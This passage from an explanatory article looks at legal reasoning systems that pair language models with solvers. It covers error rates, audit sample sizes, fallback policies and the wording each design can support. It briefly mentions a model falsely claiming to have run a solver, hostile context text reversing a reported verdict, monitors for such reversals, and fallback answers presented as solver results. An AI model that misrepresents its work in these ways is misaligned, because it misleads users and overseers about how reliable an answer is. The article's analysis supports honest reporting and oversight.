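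Comparing the original English text with its reconstruction addresses the gap. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), which is about statements on program code, does this clause by clause in both directions. For the contract, this comparison should show that the reconstruction lacks the condition "if asked". But a language model or a person has to judge whether the two texts mean the same thing, so a solver no longer verifies the result.

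### How many cases to check

Suppose an auditor re-executes a sample of cases and finds no mismatch. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is *r*, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no mismatch in *n* cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. With a true rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean cases in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Setting the chance to 5% gives an upper limit on the rate with 95% confidence:

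    r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an auditor checks 300 cases and finds no mismatches, the result supports a mismatch rate below 1%, while 30 cases without a mismatch only support a rate below 10%. If the auditor finds one mismatch in 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

The *n* must include only the cases the claim covers. If the claim is about answers of "entailment" or "contradiction" and only 174 of the 300 answers were of that kind, the limit is 3/174, or 1.7%. Cases where the solver failed or returned "unknown" don't count as clean. The same rule applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for side effects of drugs. If 60 of the 300 clauses contain nested exceptions, the limit for those clauses is 3/60, or 5%.

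Auditors can easily overestimate how independent their test cases are. Three hundred clauses from ten agreements that one law firm drafted from the same template may contain only a few dozen distinct problems, in which case the true limit could be several times higher than 1%. The result also applies only to similar cases with the same model, prompt and solver settings. An audit of non-disclosure agreements therefore provides little evidence about leases, and auditors have to repeat the audit when the model changes version.

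*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were before relying on a count of zero. An audit that compares only labels, for instance, misses every case in which a model gives the correct label but falsely claims to have run a solver.

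## What a pipeline with a solver can guarantee

An audit estimates how often a system goes wrong. Some systems that combine a language model with a solver come with the stronger promise that a proof backs each answer. A solver can provide such a proof, but the proof covers only one of the steps between the user's question and the sentence the user reads.

Huang and Deng divide the pipeline into three stages. In formalization, a language model turns the question into a formula. In decision, a solver works out the result, which they call the verdict. In narration, a language model turns the verdict into an answer. For the disclosure clause, formalization produces P and H, the solver finds both checks satisfiable, and the final answer might be "the clause leaves this open".

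The solver guarantees only that its verdict is correct for the formula it received. That guarantee holds even if the formula leaves out half the clause or the final sentence reverses the verdict.

Huang and Deng count a formalization as faithful if its formula gives the same verdict as the intended one. This is weaker than requiring the encoding itself to be faithful. An encoding that drops the words "if asked" fails only on questions whose verdict depends on those words. The formalization error rate, as they define it, therefore depends on which questions people ask.

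### How the error rates combine

Suppose that formalization leads to the wrong verdict in 10% of cases, the solver step fails in 1% (because of a bug, say, or because the software reads a timeout as an answer), and narration misreports the verdict in 2%. If the errors are independent, the share of cases in which every step works is:

    0.90 × 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.873

A perfect solver would raise this from 87.3% to 88.2%, and perfect narration as well would raise it to 90%. The remaining 10% are translation errors. If a reviewer caught and corrected 60% of those, they would fall to 4%, and the total would reach 96%.

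On a yes-or-no question, two errors can cancel out, for example if a bad translation reverses the answer and the narration reverses it back. Such cases add about 0.3 percentage points to the share of correct answers, but the user gets a wrong explanation.

Multiplying the rates assumes that a failure in one step doesn't make a failure in another more likely. That is doubtful, since a long clause with nested exceptions is probably harder both to translate and to explain. But the assumption has little effect on the total here, because the share of cases without errors can only range from 87%, if the errors never coincide, to 90%, if they overlap as much as possible.

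The assumption matters more for particular kinds of clause. An average formalization error rate of 10% could mean 2.5% on simple clauses, if they make up four fifths of the total, and 40% on the nested clauses that make up the rest. A client who asks about a nested clause would then get an error-free answer only 58% of the time.

Whether translation errors are independent also matters when a system runs twice and accepts only matching answers. If each run mistranslates 10% of cases and the errors are independent, both runs mistranslate in 1% of cases. If a misleading phrase in the contract causes the errors, both could mistranslate in up to 10%.

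### Taking the conclusion out of the model's hands

Huang and Deng tested narration on its own. They gave five open models, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, small formulas with the correct verdict and asked them to report the result. Four models always reported it correctly. Llama 3.1 8B reversed it in 4 of 240 cases. (The 240 may cover all five models, since each saw only 24 formulas per condition. Llama's own error rate would then be well above 1.7%.)

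Larger models are probably better at repeating a verdict, but the test was also easy, because the formulas had only 8 or 10 true-or-false variables and there were only two possible answers. Huang and Deng argue that the problem can only grow with richer logics and longer explanations, which is plausible but untested. They also found that hostile text in the model's context can reverse the answer it reports even when the solver's verdict is correct.

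Entailment is easy to misreport because the solver confirms it by returning "unsatisfiable", which sounds like a negative result. A model might write, "P ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable, so the contract does not support the statement." The model quotes the result correctly but draws the wrong conclusion, since the result means that the contract does support the statement. Software that only compares the quoted result with the log would accept this answer.

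Huang and Deng prove that a monitor can catch every reversal only if it compares the model's conclusion with the conclusion that the verdict implies. But a monitor that can work out the implied conclusion could simply print it. They therefore recommend computing the conclusion from the verdict and leaving the model out of that step. For contract questions, a short lookup is enough:

| P alone | P ∧ ¬H | P ∧ H | Sentence the software prints |
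|---|---|---|---|
| sat | unsat | not needed | The statement follows from the encoding. |
| sat | not needed | unsat | The encoding rules the statement out. |
| sat | sat | sat | The encoding leaves the statement open. |
| unsat | not needed | not needed | The encoding contradicts itself, so there is no answer. |
| any other combination | | | The solver did not settle the question. |

This removes narration error from the conclusion, provided the lookup is right. A model can still add an explanation below the conclusion, but the solver's guarantee doesn't cover that explanation. *Logic-LM* already used fixed rules of this kind for simple results.

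The method works only when the verdict determines the answer. If a client asks how to redraft the clause, none of these five sentences is a sufficient answer, and no lookup can supply one.

### When the program doesn't run

A system also needs a policy for solver programs that fail. When a program fails, *Logic-LM* uses ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning in English instead and includes those answers in its reported accuracy. Including them has a large effect on the result for AR-LSAT, the puzzles from the law school admission test. With GPT-4, only 32.6% of the programs ran before any repair, and 60.0% of those gave the right answer. The reported accuracy was 43.0%, compared with 35.1% for chain-of-thought alone.

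From these figures one can work out what would have happened without the fallback, as a percentage of all questions:

| Policy for failed programs | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer by chain-of-thought | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| Give no answer | 19.6 | 13.0 | 67.4 |

More than half of the right answers, 23.5 points of the 43.0, came from questions on which no solver program ran. The paper discloses the fallback, so readers shouldn't be misled. But a product that showed all the answers in one format would be laundering scope, because users would mistake two thirds of them for solver results. Marking each fallback answer as the model's own reasoning would avoid this.

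Having GPT-4 repair the programs using the error messages is a partial alternative. After the repairs, 39.8% ran, but accuracy on those fell slightly, to 58.8%. If the repairs didn't affect the programs that already ran, only about half of the newly running ones gave the right answer, and the rest turned unanswered questions into wrong answers.

Jurayj and colleagues, whose tax system gives no answer when its program fails, estimated the cost of that choice using the 100 SARA cases that ask for an amount of tax. The best setup used the hand-made encoding of the statutes and showed the model the five most similar cases with their correct translations.

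Their cost estimate imitates what a taxpayer would lose:

- If the system overstates the tax, the cost is the whole overstatement.
- If it understates the tax by more than $5,000 or 10% of the amount owed, whichever is larger, the cost is 20% of the shortfall, as under the US tax penalty.
- A smaller understatement costs nothing.
- An unanswered case costs $270, the average that an American spends on filing.

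Some of the results were:

| Set-up | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5 translates statutes and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| GPT-5, hand-made statutes | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| The same, two runs must agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |
| GPT-4.1, hand-made statutes | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| The same, two runs must agree | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40.08 |

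Jurayj and colleagues attribute the lowest cost, $15.78, to the set-up that requires two matching runs, but their results table lists that figure for a single run of GPT-5.

Under the formula, a second run made GPT-5 more expensive because it left more cases unanswered. In the single run, the five unanswered cases account for $13.50 of the $15.78, and the nine wrong answers for $2.28. With two runs, the unanswered cases cost $27.00 and the wrong answers still cost $2.28. The extra run removed wrong answers that had cost nothing under the formula and replaced some right answers with refusals. It was worth the money for GPT-4.1, whose eight wrong answers in the single run had cost about $23,400 in total. A few large mistakes can change these averages completely, and the 90% margin on GPT-4.1's single-run figure is plus or minus $342.

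The errors in the two runs were also far from independent. GPT-5 was wrong in 9% of cases in a single run. If the errors were independent, both runs would be wrong in less than 1% of cases, but they agreed on a wrong amount in 6%. The model apparently misreads some cases the same way each time.

The engine correctly executed every program that gave these wrong answers, but on facts that the model had probably translated badly, so refusing to answer when a program fails could not have caught the errors. Jurayj and colleagues do claim that the answer was reached by the path set out in the program, which a taxpayer or an auditor can inspect afterwards.

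### Translating once and executing many times

Some designs translate a document once, check the translation, and reuse it. *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (Sójka and Kowalczyk, 2026) describes one such system from the writers' own company, Delos AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates a contract's pricing and eligibility clauses into DACL, a language for commercial rules. Software then tests the translation on invented inputs, and legal engineers review it. For each later event, such as an invoice, a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, selects the relevant clauses and passes the facts to an engine, which computes the result. GPT-5 mini then writes the answer.

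On 400 synthetic events from four real contracts, the DACL system was right 99.5% of the time, compared with 82.8% for GPT-5.2, which read the whole contract for each event. The difference was largest on a shipping contract with 76 branches and price brackets, where the DACL system scored 98% and GPT-5.2 scored 46%. Both of the DACL system's errors came from GPT-5 mini, which once selected the wrong clause and once passed on an incomplete set of facts.

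These figures are good evidence that the engine executes its rules reliably, but weak evidence about translation, because the 400 events used only four contracts containing five encoded clauses in total. Even if translation failed for one clause in ten, all five would still come out right 59% of the time.

Reusing a translation also changes how errors are distributed. Suppose a company processes 1,000 invoices a month under one clause. A model that rereads the clause for each invoice and misreads it 10% of the time will get about 100 invoices wrong. If the model translates the clause once, with a 10% chance of a serious misreading, it will probably get no invoices wrong but could get nearly all wrong. The expected number of errors is about the same, but the single misreading is much easier to find, and correcting it fixes every later invoice.

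Sójka and Kowalczyk acknowledge that an error in reading a clause recurs until someone corrects it, and they recommend human review for high-value contracts. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion, which calls for legal systems that operate without human supervision.

*SCOPE*, an October 2026 system from the company Plurai, leaves more of the judgment to language models. It is unrelated to the theorem-proving system of the same name described earlier. It compiles policies for AI systems, not statutes, into Python programs. One policy requires a customer-service assistant to hand over to a human when a customer has raised the same unresolved problem at least three times. For such a rule, ordinary code can count the messages exactly, while a small model decides whether two messages raise the same problem.

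The programs were right in 78% to 87% of cases on four tasks when the small model GPT-5.4 nano answered the questions, compared with 38% to 60% when the same model read the policy directly. They were also more consistent. On one task, 5% to 7% of their answers changed at least once over five runs with two open models, compared with 37% of GPT-5.5's answers when it worked without such a program. This consistency doesn't prove that the answers are correct. The developers acknowledge that the approach gives up formal guarantees and that its correctness depends on how a stronger model read the policy.

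### Solvers in criminal cases

Other designs give the solver a central role but leave the meaning of the verdict open. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for Chinese criminal law, first called L4M and later L4L. One language model extracts facts and statutes for the prosecution, and another does the same for the defence. A third translates the facts and statutes into Z3 formulas, and a "judge" model writes the decision.

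In the paper's example, a man with earlier drug convictions sold two grams of methamphetamine and six drug tablets. The solver program goes through four sentencing rules from harshest to mildest and stops at the first that is satisfiable together with the facts. The first three fail, and the last gives a prison term of up to three years. The system's final sentence was two years, while the real court imposed one year and two months. Both terms fit the solver's verdict, so the verdict supports the three-year limit (if the facts are right) but not the choice of two years. The exact term can't be computed from the verdict because the verdict allows more than one.

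The test is also weaker than it looks, because "satisfiable" means only that the facts don't rule out a rule's conditions, whereas a court needs facts that establish them. If the extracted facts omitted the quantity of drugs, the harshest rule, for large quantities, would be satisfiable, and the program would select a penalty of fifteen years in prison, life imprisonment or death. L4M fills in default values for missing facts, which can prevent this result, but the penalty then depends on the default. Checking that the facts *entail* the conditions would be safer, since a missing quantity would leave the rule unproved.

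When facts conflict, the solver returns a minimal set of conflicting formulas, and the extracting model revises or drops them. Chen and colleagues allow three rounds of this, after which human lawyers can step in. The process can settle a dispute for the wrong reason. If the prosecution claims that a man sold 12 grams and the defence claims 8, dropping either figure makes the formulas consistent. Under the published rules, 12 grams means more than seven years in prison, and 8 grams without aggravating circumstances means at most three. The solver can identify the conflict but can't determine how much the man sold.

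*Which Changes Matter?* (2026) describes a similar system, LexGuard, which repeats its reasoning until the formulas are satisfiable or it has rejected every candidate statute. According to the paper, the judgment rests on a solver's verification of which statutes apply, not on direct generation by a language model. This is a fair description of the decision step, but a language model still helps determine which facts reach the solver. If the loop rewards consistency, it may remove true facts that cause a conflict as well as false ones.

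### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a related service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's response against written rules. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), the service offers "provable assurance" in detecting false output and "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99% figure and recommends the service to regulated industries, including legal services.

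AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes the conditions. The customer uploads a document of rules, and the service extracts logical rules and variables from it. A report links each extracted rule to its source, and the customer is supposed to review and test the rules. When the chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the question and the response into the same variables, and the service checks them against the rules. *VERAFI* (2025) identifies this as an autoformalization method that uses SMT-LIB.

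The results correspond closely to the labels for contracts:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The rules support the response (entailment). |
| Invalid | The response contradicts the rules (contradiction). |
| Satisfiable | The response could be true or false, depending on further assumptions (neutral). |
| Impossible | The premises or the rules contradict each other. |
| Translation ambiguous | The translation fell below a confidence threshold that the customer set. |
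| Too complex | The question exceeded the service's processing limits. |

The last two let the service report that it has no answer, which the three labels in the contract study did not allow. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* describes the threshold as a way to avoid giving a potentially incorrect result, but the threshold can't catch a mistranslation made with high confidence.

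A "valid" result covers only what the variables capture. AWS gives the example of a student who claims, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the rules accept a doctor's note and have no variable for whether it is genuine, the service may find the statement valid. The formula correctly represents the rest of the claim but omits "fake," the most important word. A contract policy with no variable for the purpose of a disclosure would have the same problem with the disclosure clause.

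The 99% figure and the word "provable" therefore describe different things. If the solver is right about every formula it decides, the remaining errors must come mainly from translating the rules or the response. "Up to 99%" measures the whole service's best performance, and nobody can prove such a rate for a new customer's documents. AWS also advises, in a post for financial firms, that automated reasoning needs precise rules and isn't suitable for subjective decisions. This excludes many legal questions, such as whether someone took reasonable care.

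The service has one advantage over the pipeline that Huang and Deng describe. The chatbot writes its response before the solver checks it, so the solver can check the same sentence that the user reads. This replaces the narration step with a second translation, from the response into logic, which can also fail. The service only reports its findings. The customer's own software then shows, rewrites or withholds the response, and any rewritten response needs a new check.

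### Wording that each design can support

These differences can be expressed in a sentence or two next to the answer. The wording below is invented, but each row claims only what the design can back up:

| What happened | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| The model read the text or the encoding, and no solver ran. | "This is the model's reading of the clause." |
| A solver program failed and the model answered instead. | "The formal check failed. This is the model's reading." |
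| Code combined a model's answers to smaller questions. | "A program applied the policy to the model's answers, listed below." |
| A solver ran and the model wrote the conclusion. | "A solver returned the attached result. The model's interpretation of it follows." |
| A solver ran and software computed the conclusion. | "According to the solver, this follows from the attached encoding, which a language model wrote and nobody has reviewed." |
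| The same, and a separate program verified the certificates. | "Proved from the attached encoding, which a language model wrote and nobody has reviewed." |
| The same, and a lawyer compared the encoding with the contract. | "Proved from this encoding, which a named person reviewed." |

The wording in the first row is right for the model-run answers that Wang and colleagues collected. Such an answer may still be correct, and a good reading is enough for many clients.

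The software that holds the record of the run should generate the wording. If the language model generates it, the word "proved" is no more reliable than the rest of the model's account.

The reviewer's name is useful only if the reader knows what that person checked. Someone who approved only an English summary hasn't reviewed the encoding. The reviewer should have compared each formula with its clause, looked for missing conditions, and separately approved any premise that the contract doesn't state. The facts of the case need review too, because a well-reviewed encoding of a tax statute can still produce the wrong bill if the income entered is wrong.

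For the disclosure clause, a complete statement might read: "The solver proved from encoding 12, which solicitor Maria Keller compared with the agreement on 2 October, that the recipient may use confidential information only for purposes stated in the agreement. The proof assumes that the agreement states every purpose for which the other party disclosed confidential information. Ms Keller has not confirmed this assumption." A client could act on this statement, starting by checking the agreement's list of purposes.
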